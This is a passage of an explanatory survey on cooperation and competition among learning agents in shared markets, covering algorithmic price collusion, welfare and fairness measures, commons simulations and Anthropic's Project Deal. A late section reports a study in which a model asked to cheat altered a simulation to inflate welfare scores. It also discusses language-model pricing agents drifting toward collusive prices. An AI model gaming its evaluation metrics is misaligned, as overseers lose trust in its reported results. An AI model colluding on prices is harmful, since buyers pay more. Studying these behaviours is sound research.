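# Cooperation and competition among learning agents in shared markets: when a balance raises total welfare

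## Learning agents, shared markets and three kinds of balance

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the results it gets. Businesses already leave much of their pricing, bidding and trading to such programs. Agents share a market when they sell, buy, bid for or draw on the same goods, so that each one's choices affect what the others earn. Whoever builds an agent for such a market has to decide whether it should pursue only its owner's payoff, give some weight to the other agents' payoffs, or cooperate in some activities and compete in the rest. Researchers disagree about which of these leaves everyone affected best off, partly because "balance" has more than one meaning.

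In the simplest case, rival sellers each leave their prices to a program. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulate a small market of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two firms sell competing products for 300 periods, each through its own language-model agent. After every period, each agent receives both prices but only its own sales and profit. Neither is told how demand depends on price, and they cannot send each other messages. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters of generative AI for pricing. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point to software vendors' blueprints for merchant agents that read a shop's catalogue and stock and prepare price changes for a human to approve. These deployments are too recent to have produced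 public data at scale (*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, 2026), so most of the evidence on language-model sellers comes from simulated markets.

Agents can also draw on a common stock, such as a fishery or a pasture. Whoever takes a unit today keeps all of it, but every user shares the loss of regrowth. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) simulated such settings with language-model agents and measured how much the group gained, how often the resource survived and how far the agents overused it.

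Some firms need each other but still compete. Suppose two online retailers let their agents pool records of past orders to forecast demand better, and the same agents then compete on price for the same customers. Each retailer gains from its rival's data but gives up some advantage by sharing its own. Huang and colleagues open with a similar case, in which two firms' agents work together on a software project. Each agent can put in high effort, put in low effort, or contribute nothing and still benefit from the result.

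### How the agents adapt

A reinforcement learner keeps a score for each action and corrects the scores by trial. In Q-learning, the method behind many of the pricing experiments, the scores sit in a table with one cell for every pairing of a situation (say, last period's prices) with a price the agent could charge. The cell holds an estimate of all the profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profit counting for less. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) sets out the cycle: the agents choose their prices, the profits come in, and each agent rewrites the single cell it has just used. The rule is

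new value = (1 − η) × old value + η × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)

where η is the learning rate and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. Suppose the cell for "charge 10" holds 50. The agent charges 10, the rival undercuts, and the profit is 0. The best cell in the situation that follows holds 40. With δ = 0.95 and η = 0.1 the new value is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 38 = 48.8, and a price of 10 looks slightly worse than before. With a learning rate of 0 the cell would stay at 50 for ever, and with a rate of 1 it would drop straight to 38, the two extremes that *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) describes. Early on the agent tries many prices at random. Later it mostly charges whichever price has the highest value.

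A language-model agent has no such table. In Fish and colleagues' design each call to the model starts with no memory of the previous call, and what changes from period to period is the text that goes in. That text contains:

- the goal, which is to maximise profit in the long run;
- the product's cost, and wording that discourages prices above a ceiling;
- the last 100 periods of market history: both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit;
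- a page of "plans and insights" that the agent wrote for itself one period earlier.

The model explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price. The notes affect later prices. When the researchers rewound a run and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent went on to set substantially higher prices. Agents with other designs behave differently. Bichler and colleagues also tested agents that work from a summary of the history and choose only every 25 periods. Each choice is a set of probabilities from which the program draws the agent's prices.

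Bichler and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of agent by how they treat a rival. A rival affects a conventional learner only through the payoffs that feed a fixed statistical rule. A language-model agent can state a guess about how the rival will respond, and may pass up a profitable price cut today because it expects the rival to cut its price too. The two kinds also differ in speed. In a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer, simple learners that saw only their own profits needed between 100,000 and ten million periods to settle near competitive prices. Learners that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 periods when they faced each other. Fish's experiment with language-model agents lasted 300 periods in total.

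When several agents learn in the same market, each one's environment includes the others. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy, given suitable learning rates and enough exploration, only if the rules of the environment don't change. A rival that is also learning breaks this assumption. In the example above, the rival's undercut may have been a random trial, and by the time the first agent has marked down its high price, the rival may have gone back up. Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a moving target because each agent optimises against policies that keep changing. An agent can't average these changes away as noise because, as the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses, they come from the structured learning of the other agents. The outcome therefore depends on which kinds of learners share the market.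 Much of the theory assumes that every agent uses the same learning rule, but Bichler and colleagues expect real markets to mix conventional learners, language-model agents of several designs and fixed pricing rules.

### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Without a fixed environment, agents have no single best policy to aim for, so theorists ask instead which choices a group of agents could settle on. The usual answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the game below, two agents each cooperate or defect, and each cell gives agent A's payoff, then agent B's.

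| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents cooperate, either one can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If only one defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. If both defect, an agent that switches alone falls from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of this game, known as the prisoner's dilemma, although both agents would get three times as much by cooperating.

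The prisoner's dilemma is one of the social dilemmas, in which each agent has a reason to defect although all are better off if all cooperate. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, distinguish two such reasons: greed, when a lone defector gets more than a cooperator among cooperators (here 4 against 3), and fear, when an agent facing a defector does better by defecting too (here 1 against 0). The prisoner's dilemma has both. If the lone defector's payoff falls from 4 to 2, greed disappears and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one as well, so the agents must now trust each other enough to reach the better of the two. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt. Learning agents in a stag hunt need only a push towards the good equilibrium, while those in a prisoner's dilemma need a change in what they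 want or in the rules they play under.

All three settings can take this form. Defecting means undercutting, overfishing, or using the rival's data while withholding one's own. But the table lists only the players' payoffs. In the shop market, buyers pay the 3 that each seller earns by keeping prices high, and buyers are not players in the game. The best outcome for the two sellers therefore may not maximize total surplus, which adds the buyers' gains to the sellers' payoffs.

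The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that toy experiments with language models are weak evidence about real deployments, because the models' training data probably includes the famous games and their choices can change with the wording of the story around the payoffs. It recommends studying the properties of agents, including altruism and spite, one at a time.

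### The cooperation weight

A single number can carry both of those properties. An agent with cooperation weight w maximises

own payoff + w × (sum of the other agents' payoffs).

An agent with w = 0 is self-interested. An agent with w above zero is prosocial, and at w = 1 it counts everyone's payoff equally. An agent with w below zero is spiteful and gives up some of its own payoff to lower the others'.

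In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent facing a cooperator values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 4 + 0w, so it cooperates once w exceeds 1/3. Facing a defector, it values cooperating at 0 + 4w and defecting at 1 + w, so the threshold is again 1/3. Two agents with weights of 0.3 both defect, and two with weights of 0.4 both cooperate. In this game, a change in an agent's weight affects its choice only if the weight crosses 1/3.

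The literature gives weight to other agents' payoffs in several ways, and the weights are not interchangeable. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds a multiple of the group's total payoff to the agent's own. Huang and colleagues follow this approach and call the multiple λ. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) blends the agent's own payoff with the group total in shares of 1 − α and α. Another version blends the agent's own payoff with the total payoff of the other agents only, in shares of 1 − v and v.

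The conversions work because the group total already includes the agent's own payoff, and because multiplying everything an agent maximises by the same positive number doesn't change its choices. So own + λ × total equals (1 + λ) × own + λ × others, and dividing by 1 + λ leaves a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on the others. In the α version, the two shares of the agent's own payoff add up to 1, so α is already the weight on the others. Dividing by 1 − v converts the v version.

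| The agent maximises | Cooperation weight w | Threshold in the game above |
|---|---|---|
| own + λ × group total | λ/(1 + λ) | λ = 1/2 |
| (1 − α) × own + α × group total | α | α = 1/3 |
| (1 − v) × own + v × others' total | v/(1 − v) | v = 1/4 |

One half, one third and one quarter thus describe the same agent. The scales also end in different places. As λ grows, w approaches 1 but never reaches it, while v reaches full cooperation at one half, and a higher v describes an agent that cares more about the others than about itself. Apt and Schäfer list another version that divides the group's share by the number of agents, n, so a fixed setting means a smaller w as the group grows. Xu and colleagues start from the α version but apply it to the logarithms of payoffs, so thresholds from that model have no fixed equivalent in w.

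The weight describes what an agent pursues, which its behaviour may not reveal. A purely self-interested seller may keep its price high for years because it expects a cut to start a price war, and an observer could mistake that for goodwill. The builder of a reinforcement learner can write the weight into the reward, but a language-model agent gets its objective from a prompt, so an observer has to estimate its weight from what it does. The weight also covers only the other agents in the game. Two sellers with w = 1 therefore maximise their combined profit, as a monopolist owning both shops would.

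### What "balance" can mean

In one kind of balance, every agent cares somewhat about the others, with the same weight w between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues limit their theory to a shared weight, and Apt and Schäfer base their measure on one.

Balance can also mean a mixed population, in which some agents are cooperative and others selfish. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* allows for this by giving each player its own α. Apt and Schäfer cite work by Hoefer and Skopalik (2009) that drops intermediate weights altogether and asks how many pure altruists a congestion game needs before the best outcome becomes an equilibrium. (In a congestion game, agents choose among roads or machines that get slower as more agents use them.)

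Balance can also mean a division by activity, where the same agents cooperate in one activity and compete in another, as the two retailers do when they pool data and compete on price. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a collection of test environments for learning agents, describe a split in management research. Some scholars place cooperation and competition at opposite ends of one line, while others treat them as separate axes, so that a firm can be high on both. A single cooperation weight gives only a position on the line, so it can't describe a division by activity, which needs at least one weight per activity. Pant and Yu built their environments on the single line, so results from them bear more directly on intermediate weights than on divided activities.

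In the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed population earns a higher joint payoff than a uniform one when the average weight is 1/4, but a lower one when the average is 1/2. If both agents have a weight of 1/4, both defect and their joint payoff is 2. If one has a weight of 1/2 and the other 0, the joint payoff is 4, all of which goes to the selfish agent. At an average of 1/2, two agents with a weight of 1/2 each cooperate and earn 6 between them, whereas a full cooperator and a selfish agent still earn only 4.

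Suppose the two retailers play the game twice, once over data and once over prices. With a weight of 1/2 in both games, they share data, keep prices high and earn 12. With a weight of 1 for data and 0 for prices, which has the same average, they share data but undercut each other, and earn 8. The retailers prefer the equal weights, but their customers, who pay the high prices, have good reason to prefer the unequal ones. A finding about one kind of balance therefore does not necessarily hold for another.

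There are three competing views about how to design learning agents. The first is that agents, especially rival sellers, should pursue their own payoffs and leave competition to protect everyone else. The second is that builders should design agents to give weight to the payoffs of others. The third, coopetition, is that rivals should cooperate where that creates value and compete over how to divide it.

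## How system-wide outcomes are measured

Supporters of these three views can agree on every fact about a market and still disagree about which agents suit it best, because they count different people's gains. This disagreement can arise even in a market with only two sellers.

### One market, counted two ways

Two sellers make the same product, and each decides how much to make. After subtracting the cost of making a unit, the price is 12 minus the sellers' total output. If seller 1 makes q₁ units and seller 2 makes q₂, seller 1 with cooperation weight w maximises

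q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂) + w × q₂ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

Seller 1 earns the current price on an extra unit, but selling it lowers the price of all the other units. A self-interested seller counts only the loss on its own units, while a prosocial one also counts the loss on its rival's units, with weight w. The gain and the losses balance when 12 − 2q₁ − (1 + w)q₂ = 0. Seller 2 faces the same condition with the labels swapped, so if both make q units, then 12 = (3 + w)q and q = 12/(3 + w).

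Buyers gain the difference between what each unit is worth to them and what they pay for it. This difference falls steadily from total output on the first unit to zero on the last, so buyers' total gain is half the square of total output.

| Weight w | Total output | Price after costs | Buyers' gain | Joint profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 6.86 | 5.14 | 23.5 | 35.3 | 58.8 |
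| 1 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 36 | 54 |

When w rises from 0 to 1, the sellers gain 4 and the buyers lose 14. Total surplus is highest at w = −1, where each seller cares only about out-earning the other, rather than at self-interest (w = 0). Output is then 12 and the price just covers costs, so buyers get the entire surplus of 72 and sellers earn nothing. Real sellers also have fixed costs, which the example leaves out, so they would not stay in such a market for long.

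Now suppose that the two agents are herders on a shared pasture. Each puts out q animals, and each animal yields 12 minus the size of the whole herd, because the animals compete for grass. The algebra is the same, but there are no buyers. Only the joint payoff counts, and it rises from 32 to 35.3 to 36 as the herd shrinks from 8 animals to 6. Cooperation is pure gain here, and full cooperation beats half. (If the herders sold milk to a village with no other supply, the buyers would be back.)

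The joint payoff is the sum of what the agents themselves receive, R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. Huang and colleagues define social welfare this way. The definition suits the pasture, but in the shop market it would make the monopoly price the best possible outcome. The sum should also use what agents earn, not the objectives they maximise. At w = 1 each seller's objective equals 36, so adding the objectives would give 72, although the two sellers earned 36 together.

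Total surplus includes buyers' gains but leaves out anyone who neither buys nor sells, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. It also treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever receives it. Researchers sometimes have good reason to leave participants out. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) add cheating agents to a simulated barter market and count only the honest agents' gains. If they also counted the cheaters' gains, a stolen good would add as much to measured welfare as a traded one.

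### The profit-gain index

Research on pricing algorithms usually condenses the profit column of such a table into one number. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, define it as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The competitive profit is what each seller earns in the Nash equilibrium of a single round when all sellers are self-interested. The index is therefore 0 at that equilibrium and 1 at monopoly. In the worked market, each seller earns 16 at w = 0, 17.63 at w = 0.5 and 18 at w = 1, so the index at w = 0.5 is 1.63/2, or about 0.82.

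A weight of one half thus brings the sellers 82% of the way to monopoly profit but raises the price only 57% of the way from 4 to 6. Profit changes little near its peak, so the last part of the price rise earns the sellers almost nothing, although buyers still pay for it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses prices instead of profits in its "collusion index", which would be 0.57 here. Readers can't compare scores across papers without checking each paper's formula.

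Low scores also need careful interpretation, because buyers can lose more than sellers gain. In the simulations of *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), profit gains ranged from 10% to 60%, with a mean of about 30%. In the example market, an index of 0.3 would mean a price of 4.33 instead of 4. The sellers together would gain 1.2, and the buyers would lose 2.6.

Buyers can pay more than the goods cost to make even when the score is zero. At w = 0, the price is 4 above cost, and total surplus is 64 out of a possible 72. The index can fall below zero, as Calvano and colleagues note, because agents can price below the competitive equilibrium.

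A high score doesn't prove collusion either, because goodwill, threats and poor learning can all produce the same score. For Calvano and colleagues, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. They point to earlier experiments by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which learners held back output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory, and so couldn't have punished anyone. Those learners may have failed to find their best strategy. The sellers in the worked market reach 0.82 because each gives weight to the other's profit.

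On the pasture, the formula also gives 0.82 at w = 0.5, but there the score is the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the herders have secured. A high score is therefore good on the pasture, even though it is bad in the shop market.

### Distance from the best possible outcome

Two ratios compare what agents reach in equilibrium with the best outcome anyone could arrange. They are

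- price of anarchy = best possible welfare / welfare in the worst equilibrium;
- price of stability = best possible welfare / welfare in the best equilibrium.

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, the best joint payoff is 6 and the only equilibrium yields 2, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 3. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, so the price of stability falls to 1 while the price of anarchy stays at 3. The gap between the two ratios shows how much the agents could gain by coordinating on a better equilibrium, with their preferences unchanged.

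The agents can achieve that gain only if someone can find the equilibria and the agents can settle on one. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, Shedlezki and Agmon (2026) study two travellers who can shorten their own journeys by meeting at certain points. They prove that at least one equilibrium always exists and give an efficient algorithm that lists every equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both travellers. These equilibria can favour different travellers, so Shedlezki and Agmon use bargaining theory to choose among them.

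Huang and colleagues use a difference instead of a ratio. Their "cooperation gap" is the best possible joint payoff minus the joint payoff in the best equilibrium of self-interested agents, averaged over the situations the agents might face. In a prisoner's dilemma where the best joint payoff is 6 and the equilibrium joint payoff is 2, the gap is 4.

Both ratios depend on whose welfare is counted. On the pasture, the price of anarchy is 36/32 = 1.125 at w = 0, and it falls to 1.02 at w = 0.5 and to 1 at w = 1. In the shop market, with total surplus as the welfare measure, it is also 1.125 (72/64) at w = 0, but it rises to 1.22 at w = 0.5 and to 1.33 at w = 1. The price of anarchy is best known from routing games, where drivers share congested roads. Those games have no buyers, so their results may not carry over to markets.

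The ratios can also change even when the agents' choices stay the same. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives an extra 10 whatever they choose, defection remains the only equilibrium, but the price of anarchy drops from 3 to 26/22, or 1.18. The ratios also describe equilibria, which learning agents may not reach. At the settings Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the two pricing programs reached an equilibrium in only about half of the sessions.

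For an auction, the usual yardstick is the share of possible gains that the bidders and seller realise:

value of the items to those who win them / highest total value that any allocation could achieve.

If one bidder values a painting at 10 and another at 8, the auction achieves 100% of the possible value when the first wins and 80% when the second does. The price doesn't affect this share. If the two bid against each other, the painting sells to the first for about 8. If they agree beforehand not to compete, it might sell to the same bidder for 1. The seller then receives 7 less, but the auction is fully efficient in both cases.

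### How the gains are divided

The same total can be divided in very different ways. Suppose that in the shop market one seller is fully cooperative, with a weight of 1, and the other is self-interested, with a weight of 0. The cooperative seller makes nothing, because any unit it made would reduce its rival's profit by more than it added to its own. The self-interested seller makes 6 units and earns 36. Output, price, joint profit and total surplus are all the same as when two full cooperators split production equally.

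| Measure | Formula | Two full cooperators (18 and 18) | One of each (36 and 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint payoff | sum of all Rᵢ | 36 | 36 |
| Gini-based equality | 1 − (sum of \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| over all ordered pairs) / (2n × sum of all Rᵢ) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst-off payoff | smallest Rᵢ | 18 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | product of all Rᵢ | 324 | 0 |

The equality score is 1 when everyone gets the same payoff, and in a group of n agents it can't fall below 1/n unless somebody's payoff is negative. The most lopsided division between two sellers therefore still scores 0.5. With negative payoffs, the scale no longer holds. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) reports an average equality of −3.06 in one game. The score also ignores the total payoff, so two sellers with 1 each get the same score as two with 18 each.

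An equality score can be high even when one agent earns considerably more than the others. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) let groups of four language-model agents draw on a shared pool for 12 rounds. In one version, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the other three had taken. With GPT-5 in every role, the pool lasted all 12 rounds, as it did without a boss, and the total payoff rose slightly, from 925 to 942. Equality fell only from 1.000 to 0.938. But the boss took more than a fair share of the sustainable amount in every round, and if the other three earned alike, a score of 0.938 means that the boss earned about 36% more than each of them. GPT-5 did unusually well. Across the eleven models tested, adding a boss cut the share of runs in which the pool survived by about a third.

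Judging an outcome by its worst-off member ignores everyone above the minimum, so payoffs of 5 and 5 rank above 4 and 100. Nash welfare, the product of all payoffs, is a compromise between this measure and the total payoff. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the payoffs' logarithms, so a 10% gain counts equally whoever receives it. But a single zero payoff makes the product zero, and two negative payoffs give a positive product. The ranking also depends on where the zero point of the payoff scale is set.

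Indices of collusion have the same problem. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) separates the joint index from each firm's own profit gain. For the mixed pair of sellers, the individual gains are (36 − 16)/2 = 10 and (0 − 16)/2 = −8, and their average is 1, the same as the monopoly score. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) considers the geometric mean, which falls more sharply than a simple average when one firm deviates from collusion. With negative gains set to zero, however, the geometric mean gives the mixed pair 0, the fully competitive score, even though buyers pay the monopoly price. The paper acknowledges this drawback and instead uses a generalised mean with a parameter of 0.5, which averages the square roots of the gains and squares the result. This gives the mixed pair 2.5, well above the monopoly score of 1.

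Even with the buyers included, the ranking depends on whether they count as one party or many. If they count as one, they gain 32 under competition (w = 0), while the sellers gain 16 each. Under the cartel (w = 1), all three parties gain 18. Equality is then perfect and the worst-off payoff is at its highest, so both measures rank the cartel above competition. Nash welfare ranks competition higher, by 8,192 to 5,832. If the same gains are divided among a hundred buyers, the average buyer gets 0.32 under competition and 0.18 under the cartel. The buyers are now the worst off, so the worst-off measure also ranks competition higher.

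### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare test of these questions with real goods. In December 2025 the company set up a week-long classified-ads market for 69 of its employees. Its language model Claude asked each of them what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend and posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

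The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants completed a survey about all four copies before learning how they differed and which one was real. In the real one, an all-Opus market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

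The differences between models emerged from the mixed markets:

- For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12.
- When an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus.
- People with Opus completed about two more deals each.

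The same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Total surplus is the same in both cases. If the bike was worth $30 to its owner and $80 to the buyer, for example, the sale created $50 of value at either price, but the seller's share rose from $8 to $35. The total dollar value of all deals, which a market operator would most naturally report, is an even worse guide because it rises when buyers overpay.

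Participants rated deals made by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have shown who was doing worse.

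Asking for a tougher agent didn't clearly help either. Sellers who requested aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less. With so few participants, a modest effect could have gone undetected. The price gaps between models have stronger statistical support, though Anthropic cautions that they may be overstated if Opus was also better at choosing deals. The participants were volunteers from a single company with little at stake, and strangers in a commercial market might watch their agents' prices more closely.

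### Outcomes over time

A total for one period does not show whether a shared resource will last. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of language-model agents sharing a resource. It measures survival time, the number of months (up to 12) for which the stock stays above a collapse threshold. The survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months.

A group that takes nothing survives as long as one that harvests well, so survival time needs to be paired with a measure of how much the group uses the pool. These measures can still conflict with total payoff. In Borah's game among equals, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both kept the pool alive for all 12 rounds. GPT-5 used all the pool could sustainably give, for an efficiency of 1.00 against GPT-4o's 0.81, yet GPT-4o earned the higher total payoff, 1,052 against 925. This happened because a dollar taken from the pool was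 worth a third of a dollar to the agent that took it, while a dollar left in was worth a quarter of a dollar to each of the four agents. A group would therefore have earned the most by taking nothing, even though that would have lowered its efficiency score.

Survival time also covers only the rounds up to round 12, whereas a real fishery has no set final round. In the version with a boss, the other GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents first took more than their fair share in round 12, when no later round remained in which it could hurt them.

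Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argue in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that no single number can track a group with mixed motives, so they use four measures. Efficiency is the group's reward per time step, and equality is the Gini-based score above. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, so a late average means the resource has lasted. Peace is the average number of agents in play, which falls when agents fire a beam that removes a rival for 25 steps.

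In one experiment, self-interested learners gathered apples that grew back faster when more apples were left nearby. The agents first learned to harvest so quickly that they stripped the map, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. They then learned to shoot each other, which left fewer agents in play at any moment and allowed the apples to grow back. Efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, while peace declined steadily. Whether the overall outcome improved depends on how much weight is given to peace.

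Researchers who want a single score must first decide how much each measure counts. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines five GovSim measures into one score. Survival time, survival rate and overuse each get a quarter of the weight, and the agents' gains and equality each get an eighth. Three quarters of the score reflects the state of the resource, and different weights could rank the same groups differently.

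Recovery after a shock needs a measure of its own. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) defines cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, turn this into a score. They take several indicators, such as the number of apples left or the inequality of consumption, and divide each one's value in a disturbed run by its value in an undisturbed run. If the shock comes at time s, the low point at time l and the end at time e, the score for one indicator is

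(s + F × (l − s) + R × (e − l)) / e,

where F is the ratio during the decline and R the ratio during the recovery. (The paper writes F and R as integrals, but they have to be averages if a group that loses nothing is to score 1.) Suppose the shock comes at step 40, the low point at step 50 and the end at step 100, with average ratios of 0.6 and 0.8. The score is (40 + 6 + 40)/100 = 0.86. A harmonic mean then combines the indicators, so that one bad result weighs heavily: three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 give 0.6, where an ordinary average would give 0.75.

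Because the time before the shock counts in full, the same damage lowers the score less if it comes later. More seriously, a group that does badly even without a shock has little to lose, so it can score close to 1 by continuing to do badly. Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, ran into this problem when comparing groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, so they replaced each group's own baseline with one shared by all. Measured against the shared baseline, the human groups were more resilient.

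Their experiment also exposed an oddity in the equality score, in which protecting a resource can count as unfairness to the agent destroying it. Every group played alongside a program that harvested without restraint. When the members of a group could talk to each other, equality fell slightly. The authors suggest this was probably because the members kept the program away from the apples.

### When agents raise the score and not welfare

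Several measures may be better than one for judging agents, and Gallego finds that they can also be better for training them. In this study, language models wrote one program for all ten agents to run in a game called Cleanup, where apples grow only while agents keep a river clean. Each apple adds 1 to an agent's reward, and each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1. After each attempt, the model received either the average reward alone or the reward together with Perolat and colleagues' four measures. Adding the measures helped the stronger of the two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raise efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54.

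Gallego explains that average reward can be equally low with too few cleaners, because the apples stop growing, and with too many, because the losses from cleaning offset the harvest. But too few cleaners lead to low sustainability, while too many lead to low equality, because the cleaners bear the losses while the others eat the apples.

The same study shows how the measures can fail. In a separate test, Gallego asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for ways to cheat. The programs had access to the simulation itself, and the model found five ways to alter the game. Some cleared the waste or made apples appear without any agent doing the work. When a single agent ran one such program among nine ordinary apple collectors, efficiency rose to 5.99, more than twice the best result without cheating, and sustainability rose to about 500, compared with 433.

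Ng and Shen describe these attacks as exploiting the definitions of the metrics, but Gallego's account suggests a different cause. The formulas correctly added up the apples that agents collected, but a program could create apples. Giving the programs read-only access to the simulation would have prevented this, whereas a better welfare formula would not. Ranking the Cleanup programs by efficiency and sustainability alone would have put the cheating program first. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary runs, so the test shows what a model can do when asked. Whether cheating would emerge unprompted under longer optimisation remains an open question.

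## The case for competition: what happens when rival sellers cooperate

In the worked market, buyers gain 32 when the two sellers compete and 18 when they cooperate fully. Supporters of competition consider that loss typical. They argue that self-interest benefits outsiders in a market with prices, many traders and good rules, and that cooperation between rivals usually harms someone who isn't part of it. They conclude that a shop's pricing agent should pursue the shop's own profit and leave the other shops' agents to do the same.

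### What more sellers do for buyers

If n self-interested sellers share that market instead of two, each again adds units until its own output equals 12 − total output, so each makes 12/(n + 1) units.

| Self-interested sellers | Total output | Price after costs | Buyers' gain | Joint profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
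| 11 | 11 | 1 | 60.5 | 11 | 71.5 |

With five sellers instead of two, output rises from 8 to 10 and total surplus from 64 to 70, out of a possible 72. No seller aims to raise total surplus, but when deciding whether to produce more, each considers only how the lower price would affect its own units, which are a fifth of the total when there are five equal sellers.

Cooperation among the sellers undoes the gain. If each of the five has a cooperation weight of 3/8, output falls back to 8, as if three of them had left the market. At a weight of 1, they act as a single firm, and together they gain 16 while the buyers lose 32. Such a cartel is hard to sustain if its members are self-interested, because each earns 7.2 but could earn 12.96 by tripling its output while the others kept theirs unchanged.

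Sellers would avoid this harm if they valued their buyers' gains as highly as their own profits, because they would then choose the ideal output of 12. But a cooperation weight applies only to rivals' profits, not to buyers' gains.

The first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into its modern form in 1951, gives conditions under which self-interest wastes nothing at all:

- Everything people care about has a price, so nobody helps or harms anyone else except through trade.
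- Every buyer and seller is too small to move prices and takes them as given.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

If these conditions hold and prices balance supply with demand, no other arrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose such an arrangement existed. Whoever gained from it would receive goods that cost more than their budget, since otherwise they would have bought them already. Everyone else would receive goods worth at least as much as those they have now. At current prices, the goods would therefore be worth more in total than the economy's current output. But profit-seeking firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the arrangement is impossible.

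Two sellers violate the second condition, which is why the market in the worked example reaches only 64. A learning agent that works out how its rival responds to its prices also violates that condition. An efficient outcome may still be very unequal, since the theorem holds even if one person owns nearly everything.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using markets of this kind to steer AI agents. In one example, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The assistant whose user minds less gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency. The assistant that gave way can spend this currency on a request that matters more to its user. Neither assistant has to consider the interests of the other's user, because the payment reflects what giving way is worth. The paper also proposes auctions for allocating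 resources fairly, and "mission economies", in which market incentives direct agents towards a shared goal.

These markets need deliberate design. Tomašev and colleagues, who argue for such markets, expect that without it an agent economy will emerge by accident and be closely tied to the human one. They warn of something like the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading. They suggest that a separate currency for agents could partly contain the damage.

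### Q-learning sellers and the punishment of price cuts

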